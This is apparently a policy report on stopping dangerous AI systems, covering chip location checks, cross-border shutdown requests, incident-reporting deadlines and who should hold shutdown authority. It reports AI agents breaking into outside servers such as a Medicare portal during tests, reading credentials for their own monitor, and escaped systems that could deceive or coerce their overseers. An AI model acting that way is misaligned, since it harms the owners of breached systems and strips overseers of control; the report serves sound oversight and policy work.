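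A ping-based check limits how far away a chip could be by timing a signal between it and a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres from the server. The check can confirm that a chip is close to an approved place because nothing can make the signal travel faster. A late reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because congestion could also have delayed it.

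CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. Feldgoise still said that ping-based checks had serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are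 in.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A customer in China can also rent a chip abroad over the internet. Location checks would make smuggling riskier, but controlling who gets the computing power would also require a rule about customers.

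They would also be of limited use in an emergency. The bill's text, quoted in Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, must not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", meaning a device that disables a chip outside a permitted area. American authorities would learn that a chip was in the wrong country and then have to persuade someone there to turn it off.

### When a dangerous system runs abroad

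If an AI agent on servers in another country is breaking into hospital computer systems, the government of the country under attack can exclude the company behind it from the market, as the EU's AI Act allows. This pressures a company that wants customers there, but it doesn't stop the attacks in the meantime. It also puts no pressure on criminals running a stolen or downloaded model, because no company has sales to lose.

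An order to a local subsidiary can work faster. The subsidiary has staff and money within the government's reach, and its parent company may stop the system to protect them. But a sales office probably has no technical control over servers abroad, so the order succeeds only if the parent chooses to obey. A government has little leverage when there is no subsidiary, as in the DeepSeek case. The Garante could threaten criminal and financial penalties, but DeepSeek had not appointed the representative who should have received the Garante's letters.

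A government may also be able to order a cloud company based in its own country to suspend an account at a data centre the company owns abroad. The host country might object to a foreign government turning off machines on its soil, particularly if local businesses were using them.

Otherwise the government has to ask the host state to act, and the host will want evidence. The host may have to take a foreign intelligence service's word that one of its own companies is responsible, and it may suspect a commercial or political motive. Even a willing host might lack the legal authority it needs. American officials, for example, would lack the authority to cut power to an escaped system quickly if the British or Indian government asked them to.

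While the country under attack waits, it can block the addresses the agent is using and help the hospitals close their entry points. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions that anyone ordering a shutdown has to answer, including where the incident comes from, who owns the means of stopping it and how to contact them. When the incident crosses a border, each answer may depend on a foreign government that has no duty to reply.

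### Contacts between governments

No international agreement in force gives governments a channel for asking another government to shut down an AI system. The closest arrangement is in the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. Article 35 requires each member country to keep a contact point available at all hours to give immediate help with investigations of computer crime. The contact can give technical advice, preserve data, collect evidence and help locate suspects. This could help identify who rented the servers an AI agent was using. But the article concerns criminal investigations and doesn't oblige anyone to switch off a machine. China and Russia are also not members of the convention.

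Rival states have set up narrower channels. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange warnings about cyber incidents through the centres they already used for nuclear notifications, and to add a direct telephone line for managing a crisis. A similar arrangement for AI would let a government tell a rival that an attack came from an escaped system and not from its armed forces, though the rival would still have to decide whether to believe it.

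On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, so a G20 agreement would bind both countries, at least politically.

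The compact is only a proposal. Of its four subjects, incident disclosure would help most in an emergency, because a government that hears early about an escaped agent can start looking for it on its own networks. For a shutdown, the G20 members would also have to name officials who could receive a request at night and had the legal power to act on it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain may therefore negotiate such commitments before it has an AI law to carry them out.

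## Who must be told when access controls are breached, and how soon?

A government must know that a dangerous AI agent exists before it can ask anyone to stop the agent. Telecom companies have long had to report breaches and outages, sometimes within hours. AI developers' reporting duties are newer, and in the United States they mostly apply only after an AI system has hurt someone.

### What telecom companies must report

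The EU's main rule is Article 23 of the NIS2 directive on network security, which member states had to apply from October 2024. It covers telecom companies, cloud providers and data centres. A company must report an incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to itself, or considerable damage to others.

Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the company must send an early warning to its national cyber response team or regulator, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must add a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces that would help others recognise the attack. A final report on the cause, the impact and the remedies is due a month after this assessment. Where appropriate, the company must also tell customers whose service is likely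 to suffer.

Regulation 611/2013, which has applied since August 2013, sets a separate rule for telecom companies that lose control of personal data. The rule covers even a breach that affects one customer. The company must notify the national authority within 24 hours of detecting the breach, where feasible, and has three more days to supply missing details. The notification covers when and how the breach happened, what data it exposed, how many people it affected and what the company has done about it. The company must also tell those people without undue delay if the breach is likely to harm them, unless it had made the data unreadable, for example by encryption. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed scrapping this telecom duty.

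Companies and regulators can disagree about when a company has detected a breach. In November 2015 a customer told TalkTalk, a British broadband company, that another customer's details were visible online. TalkTalk investigated before reporting the breach on 1 December, and argued that the 24-hour reporting deadline had not started until it had done so. Britain's data protection regulator fined it £1,000. A tribunal upheld the fine in 2016, because TalkTalk had enough information to report the breach when it received the complaint. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since extended the deadline to 72 hours.

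Section 105K of the Communications Act, in force since October 2022, requires British telecom companies to tell Ofcom as soon as reasonably practicable about any security breach that significantly affects the network or service. They must also report unauthorised access that puts someone in a position to cause such a breach later. The Act sets no fixed deadline and does not list what a report must contain, but Ofcom asks companies in its guidance to report the most urgent incidents within about three hours. Under section 105J, companies must also warn users about a significant risk of a breach that could harm them, and tell them what they can do about it and whom to contact.

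India sets a shorter deadline and requires companies to report a wider range of incidents. Its Telecom Cyber Security Rules, in force since November 2024, define a security incident as an event that poses an actual or potential risk to telecom security. A company must send the central government a description of the incident and the affected system within six hours of becoming aware of it. Within 24 hours, it must add the number of users affected, the duration, the area, the effect on the service and the remedies. The government can make the incident public or require the company to do so. An October 2025 amendment extended parts of the rules to businesses that identify their customers by phone number.

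In the United States, the FCC has separate rules for data breaches and outages. Under a breach rule adopted in December 2023, a phone company must notify the FCC, the Secret Service and the FBI within seven business days. That period starts when the company reasonably determines that a breach has occurred, which can be well after the first warning. The report describes how the breach happened, the data involved and the approximate number of customers affected. The company must also notify customers within 30 days, unless harm is unlikely or investigators ask for a delay. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in August 2025, but the rule's reporting provisions also needed paperwork approval from the White House budget office. The 2007 rule that it replaces has the same seven-day deadline but doesn't require companies to notify the FCC.

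Outages must be reported much sooner. A phone company generally has 120 minutes to notify the FCC after discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and in which users could lose a combined 900,000 minutes of service. An outage affecting 30,000 people for half an hour would qualify. The first notice gives the time, place, services and number of users. The company then files a fuller report within 72 hours of discovery and a final one, with the root cause, within 30 days.

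### Which incidents AI developers must report

California's SB 53 is the main American law in force. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the 15-day report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

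The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
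- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A thief could therefore copy the weights of a frontier model without triggering a report, as long as nobody got hurt. The bill was stricter in July 2025, when it made any unauthorised access to the weights reportable (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September, lawmakers had limited several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They did so to answer the bill's opponents, according to the committee's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

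The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the deception category could have covered it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that it did. OpenAI's agents might have deceived the company, or they might just have used every available means to finish the test. The exception for tests probably would not have applied, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was small. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents could read credentials for the tool that monitored them. That fact makes subversion easier to argue but does little to settle whether catastrophic risk increased.

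They also identify a flaw in the law's logic. The duty to report depends on whether a model was deceptive or an incident shows a greater risk. A developer often cannot tell until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That aim is reasonable, but the present definition excludes much more than it requires. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition. California's November 2026 recommendations would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and cover attempted theft of weights, but they need legislation to take effect.

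New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours. They use essentially the same definition as California, so companies will have to report hardly any more often.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

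The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights by a thief or by the model itself.
- Ten days for a death.
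- Fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and the company's response, and include an analysis of the cause. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must still comply with the Act.

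The code's five-day category fits the Hugging Face break-in better than the Act's own definition does. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the company was required to report it, but that future incidents of this kind may fall outside the Act.

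The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require a company to report a covered incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Unlike the state laws, it would cover a model that hid an action from its monitors even if this did not show an increased catastrophic risk. But it excludes structured testing and does not list what a report must contain.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament in autumn 2026, would use NIS2's first two deadlines. A company would send its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre an initial notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. The bill would cover large data centres, but it is less clear whether it would cover AI developers. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes chatbots, according to UK Parliament's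 *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details will come in later regulations.

China has the shortest deadlines. Its 2023 AI rules require providers only to inform the authorities "promptly" or in a "timely" way when they find illegal content or misuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). But companies that run networks in China must also follow general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. An ordinary company has four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial internet regulator, and an operator of critical infrastructure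 has one hour. The report covers the systems affected, the harm, the steps taken and the suspected cause. A company that does not yet have all the details must send what it has and add the rest later. A final report is due within 30 days after the response ends.

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2, Article 23 | In force through national laws | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, loss or damage | 24 and 72 hours from awareness; final report a month later | National response team or regulator; some customers |
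| EU Regulation 611/2013 | In force | Any breach of personal data at a telecom company | 24 hours from detection; missing details within three more days | National authority; people likely to suffer harm |
| UK Communications Act | In force | A significant breach, or access that could lead to one | As soon as reasonably practicable | Ofcom; users at risk |
| India's telecom security rules | In force | An event posing an actual or potential risk | 6 and 24 hours from awareness | Central government |
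| FCC breach rule | Adopted in 2023; the 2007 rule applies until it takes effect | A breach of customer data | Seven business days from a reasonable determination | FCC, Secret Service and FBI; customers within 30 days |
| FCC outage rule | In force | Usually 30 minutes and 900,000 lost user-minutes | 120 minutes, 72 hours and 30 days from discovery | FCC |
| California SB 53 | In force | Actual harm, or deception showing greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority if danger is imminent |
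| California's 2026 recommendations | Proposed | Would add attempted theft of weights | 48 hours | For legislation to settle |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Take effect in 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; the code's deadlines are voluntary | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
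| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Proposed | A covered incident outside structured testing | 15 days from awareness | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposed | An incident with an actual or possible significant effect | 24 and 72 hours from awareness | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | In force | A serious network incident | One hour for critical infrastructure; four hours for most others | Internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, its supervising department and the police |

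### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

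OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, taken credentials or kept its access. The direct harm was small, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not know its server had a security flaw.

OpenAI noticed the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of earlier agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account. The company later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then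 acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

The notice went by email to an inbox that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office learned of the vulnerability nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

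The next table applies the main rules to this case. It uses 12 August as the date OpenAI became aware, although the company may have known a little earlier. The date for the victim's duties is 11 September, when Services Australia's staff first read the email.

| Rule | Did it apply? | When a report would have been due | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not: no injury, and no clear deception of OpenAI | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
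| California's proposed 48 hours | Not law; the breach was not an attempt to steal weights | 14 August, if a new definition covered it | For legislation to settle |
| New York and Illinois | Not yet in effect, and the definition is much the same | 15 August | State authorities |
| EU AI Act with the code's deadlines | Doubtful: little harm, and an internal agent | 17 August, as a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office |
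| H.R. 9917 | Not law; OpenAI could invoke the exclusion for testing | 27 August | US Secretary of Homeland Security |
| EU NIS2 | No, but it could cover a similar agency in the EU | 12 September for the early warning | The agency's own national authority |
| UK bill | Not law, and no British system involved | 12 September for a similar victim in Britain | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre |
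| Telecom rules in Britain, India and the US | No: neither party was acting as a telecom company | None | Nobody |
| China's incident rules | No: no network in China | None | Nobody |

No rule in this table would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Under the AI laws, reports go to the developer's regulators in California, Washington or Brussels. Under NIS2 and the British bill, the victim would have to report to its own government, but it cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. Nobody expects the intruder in a telecom breach to report it, because the intruder is usually a criminal or a spy. Here, though, a known business was running the intruder, had the evidence, and knew about the breach a month before the victim did.

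Australia's existing laws did not fill this gap. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact, and within 72 hours if the impact is smaller. But Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes these as duties on the infrastructure's owners and operators, and OpenAI was neither. Australia also has a notification scheme for breaches of personal data, under which organisations have 30 days to assess a suspected breach, as the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2024) notes, but OpenAI found no sign that its agent had obtained any personal data.

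*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. The reporting would cover break-ins by agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. On 10 November Albanese announced that AI companies operating in Australia would have to report breaches and accept independent checks of their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Reporting is to be "rapid", according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

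A deadline alone would not have fixed the second delay, which was on Australia's side. Even if OpenAI had sent the same email to the same inbox on 13 August, it might still have taken more than a week to reach the people who coordinate the national response. A notification duty must also specify an office that checks its messages at night and at weekends, and whom that office must tell next.

Disclosure has also been slow outside Australia. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google developed the model but the laboratory ran the test, so unless a law makes one of them responsible for reporting, each could assume that the other will do it.

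### Near misses

Telecom law has two very different ways to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. One is the FCC's outage rule, which counts lost minutes of service. The rule is easy to apply, but it mostly catches broken equipment. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counted 168 significant telecom incidents reported by European countries for 2021, and attributed 59% to system failures and only 8% to malicious acts.

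A measure of this kind also misses intrusions that don't disrupt service. In 2024 American officials discovered that a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon had got into several large US phone companies and spied on the communications of politicians and officials. The hackers wanted the networks to keep working, so there was no outage to report. The American AI laws have a similar weakness, because a model that breaks into a network and leaves it running may cause no injury.

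The British telecom rule on access that could lead to a significant breach is a better model. A similar rule for AI developers would probably have required a report on 5 July 2026, when OpenAI discovered the takeover of its internal server, six days before the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. A regulator might have asked why OpenAI was about to resume its cybersecurity tests. Parliament would have to adapt the wording because it refers to putting a "person" in a position to cause harm.

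Britain's new bill has prompted a dispute over near misses. The bill covers data-centre incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, and Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words. She also wanted to change the bill's general definition of an incident from an event "capable of having" an adverse effect to one "likely to have" one. The narrower wording would spare companies from reporting remote possibilities, but it would also exclude attempts that failed by luck, from which a regulator can learn as much as from those that succeeded. NIS2 lets companies report near misses voluntarily.

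Arnold and Llerena would have developers report information that is unexpected, that reveals advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that exposes a failure of safety or security. These are the right subjects, but a company could avoid reporting a model's misbehavior as "unexpected" by saying it had expected it. A list of events would be easier to enforce. It could include copying or trying to copy weights, reaching an outside system without permission, gaining administrator control and disabling a monitor. A developer can tell from its records whether each of these happened, without first deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

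### Too many reports

A broad reporting requirement can leave a regulator handling many trivial reports. After the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018, Britain's data protection regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. A deputy commissioner said that September that roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they didn't need to report anything. Many companies were calling to be safe. Their calls could be dealt with quickly but still took up staff time.

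The FCC has adjusted its rules to limit this. In 2016 it raised its outage-reporting threshold for the high-capacity lines that carry traffic between networks, because as capacity grew, the old threshold had come to include less important faults. Its 2023 breach rule lets a company report a breach in an annual summary if it affects fewer than 500 customers and is unlikely to harm them. The agency can still look for patterns in minor breaches without requiring an urgent report on each one.

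AI developers could do the same with the attempts, possibly thousands, that their models make during safety tests. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries could include a count of blocked escapes and disabled monitors.

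Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for another reason. If a duty applies only to what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason not to look very hard. They also think the deadline could be relaxed for many incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, so that staff can concentrate on repairs. That is right for the full analysis, but the company should still send a short first notice without delay. The same OpenAI models had hacked four other services, whose owners could have used a warning to search their own systems.

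Staged reporting lets a law require a quick notice first and a detailed account later. NIS2's early warning requires so little information that a company can write it while engineers are still working on the incident. Under such a rule, OpenAI's wish to give Australia a complete account would not have justified waiting, just as TalkTalk's investigation did not.

### Secrecy and sharing

A company will write a franker report if competitors, hackers and the press cannot read it. The FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential, because they could show an attacker where a network is weak. For years, state officials dealing with the same outages could not see the reports either. The FCC voted in 2021 to give state and federal agencies direct access if they kept the reports confidential, and that access began in September 2022.

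Public disclosure can also wait longer than a report to the authorities. In April 2024 AT&T, an American phone company, learned that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice allowed it to delay telling the public, on grounds of national security and public safety. AT&T worked with the FBI in the meantime and announced the breach in July, almost three months after learning of it.

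SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not name companies. State officials may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list foreign governments or victims as recipients. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California, the law would not have clearly authorized the state to warn the Australian government.

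Arnold and Llerena cite Article 78 of the EU AI Act as a better arrangement, because it allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They criticise some state laws, including Illinois's, for restricting what the state can share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. In Britain, the October commitments would limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Australia. Under that limit, a British regulator could have sent Australia a report about the Medicare portal, but could not have sent India a report about a portal there.

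Companies also worry that a regulator will use their report against them. A 2024 Australian law restricts what the government may do with information a company gives the National Cyber Security Coordinator after an incident. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* says the purpose is to give businesses confidence to share. Such protection should not let a company escape punishment for negligence by reporting it first. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, but the regulator can still penalise the failure that caused the breach.

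### Reporting the same incident several times

A large telecom company may have to report a single breach to a telecom regulator, a privacy regulator, a cybersecurity agency and the police. In India, it must tell the telecom department within six hours and, under separate directions from 2022, must also tell the national cyber response team within six hours. The 2022 directions apply to companies in general and list attacks on AI systems among the incidents that must be reported. In the United States, a 2023 review by the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies.

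Each reporting requirement has its own form, definitions and deadline, and the same few people usually have to fill in the forms while trying to stop the attack. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would let companies file once, through a single entry point run by ENISA, to report under several EU laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. The authorities would then work out which of them needs which information.

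From January 2027, a serious incident at an American AI developer could require reports to California within 15 days, to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and to the EU AI Office within a period that depends on the type of harm. California's SB 53 offers a partial solution. The state's Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state's. But no such rule exists, since, as Fischer and Presta note, no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The provision also does not cover foreign rules, so a full report to the AI Office would not count in California, even though the EU's Code of Practice calls for much more detail than SB 53 does.

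## Who should have the authority to order a shutdown?

Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that the June 2026 export order against Anthropic shows why American officials need a power designed for stopping dangerous AI systems. He writes that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Hendrix (2026) drew a similar lesson in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the day after the order.

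The candidates for shutdown authority differ in how quickly they can act, how much they know, and what they stand to lose. Some simple arithmetic shows how much the last difference matters.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose a shutdown costs C in lost work and revenue, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, it will cause harm H, and a shutdown would prevent a share r of that harm. With a probability p that the danger is real, the shutdown prevents an expected harm of p × r × H. It is worth its cost when

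p > C / (rH)

In a hypothetical case, withdrawing a model would cost its developer and users $50 million. The feared attack would do $5 billion of damage, and a shutdown would prevent 80% of it. Someone who counts everybody's losses equally should therefore stop the model if the chance of real danger is above 50 / (0.8 × 5,000), which is 1.25%, or 1 in 80. Shutdowns ordered near that threshold would be the right decisions even though most would turn out to have been unnecessary.

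Suppose the developer bears the whole $50 million but would pay for only a tenth of the damage, perhaps because many victims could not trace the harm to its model. Its threshold rises to 12.5%. If the chance of danger is 5%, stopping costs the developer $50 million and saves society an expected $200 million, but the developer itself saves only $20 million. The gap grows with the size of the disaster, because a company with $1 billion cannot pay for more than 1% of a $100 billion loss. Customers usually bear part of C, so a company is somewhat readier to stop than this example suggests.

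An official can lose their job for ordering a needless shutdown or for failing to stop a real danger, but doesn't pay for the losses from either mistake. Let w be the weight the official gives a dollar lost to the first mistake relative to a dollar lost to the second. The official's threshold is then wC / (wC + rH − C), which equals the original formula when w is 1.

| Decision-maker | Threshold | Decision at a 5% chance of danger |
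|---|---|---|
| Counts all losses equally | 1.25% | Stop |
| Developer that pays for a tenth of the harm | 12.5% | Continue |
| Official who weighs needless shutdowns ten times as heavily | 11.2% | Continue |
| Official who weighs missed dangers ten times as heavily | 0.13% | Stop |

An official with the authority to order a shutdown could plausibly be too reluctant to use it or too quick. Voters notice a shutdown that grounds flights for no reason, but they don't see an attack that a shutdown prevented, so officials have a political reason to hesitate. After a recent disaster, the pressure is probably to order a shutdown too readily.

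Delay also raises the threshold, because it reduces r, the share of the harm that a shutdown can still prevent. If waiting a day cuts r from 80% to 20%, the threshold rises from 1.25% to 5%. At a 3% chance of danger, a shutdown would be worth ordering on Monday but not on Tuesday.

The formula compares a shutdown with doing nothing, which is seldom the only alternative. Suppose that disabling one capability costs $5 million and prevents 40% of the harm, or $2 billion. This is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.25%. A full shutdown costs another $45 million and prevents another $2 billion of harm, so it is the better choice only if the probability is above 2.25%. A decision-maker who can order only a full shutdown will sometimes order one when disabling the capability would be better, and sometimes do nothing when the capability should be disabled.

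Nobody can measure p to within a percentage point during an incident, so the formula is more useful for predicting which way each candidate will err.

### The candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements, and several of these bodies do not yet have the power in question.

| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Seconds to hours | Best on its own model, weaker on harm elsewhere | Pays much of the cost and part of the harm | Board, customers and later lawsuits | Can play down a danger |
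| Cloud provider | Minutes | Knows the account, often not what it is running | Loses revenue; may compete with the developer | Contracts | Could cut off a rival |
| Specialist regulator | Hours to days | Good if it has already tested the model | Fears public blame; may grow close to the industry | Statute, courts and legislature | Moderate |
| Minister or security agency | Hours | Secret intelligence, but borrowed technical skill | Political | Legislature, mostly afterwards | High |
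| Court | A day or more | What the parties present | Little stake in the result | Written reasons and appeal | Low |
| State or regional government | Hours to days | Good where the developers are | Counts its own residents first | Courts and local voters | Moderate to high |
| International body | Probably weeks | What its members share | Rivalry between members | Weak | Vetoes and bargaining |

Developers can act quickly and know their systems well, but they have poor incentives to order a shutdown. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, who studied internet shutdowns for RAND, as saying that the incentives "are just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. This matches the arithmetic, although OpenAI's two pauses show that a company will sometimes pause despite those incentives.

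Colgan and colleagues identify four ways a developer's action can fail. The company may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or staff may not agree in time that they have lost control. They add that a capable system could cause these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. A developer acting alone is therefore least reliable in the most dangerous cases.

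A law can narrow the gap between the developer's interest and everyone else's. Liability makes the developer pay for more of the harm (H). Protection from customers' breach-of-contract claims after a good-faith shutdown reduces the developer's share of the shutdown's cost (C). Neither helps when the possible harm far exceeds what the developer is worth.

Cloud providers are well placed to carry out a shutdown order, but a conflict of interest makes them poor judges of a competitor's product. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to AI developers, have invested in some of them and offer competing models.

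A specialist regulator could test models in advance and know whom to call, but expertise does not guarantee a prompt decision. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that. The FAA had the knowledge and legal power to act earlier, but grounding the fleet meant immediate, visible disruption.

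Ministers can act faster because they need fewer people's agreement, and they receive intelligence that a regulator may not. Courts are harder to misuse, but a judge cannot start a case. In the United States, once somebody with a legal claim asks for a temporary restraining order, a federal judge can grant it within a day, if necessary without hearing the other side. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic way to get a shutdown today if private companies refuse to act.

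Courts are better at making a company pay for harm afterwards than at ordering a shutdown. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. If such suits succeed, developers will have to take more of the potential harm into account when they decide whether to stop a run.

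No international body can order an AI shutdown, and one modeled on existing institutions would probably be slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but cannot close a reactor. The UN Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. An international inspectorate might be more useful for confirming to a suspicious rival that a national shutdown had taken place than for ordering one.

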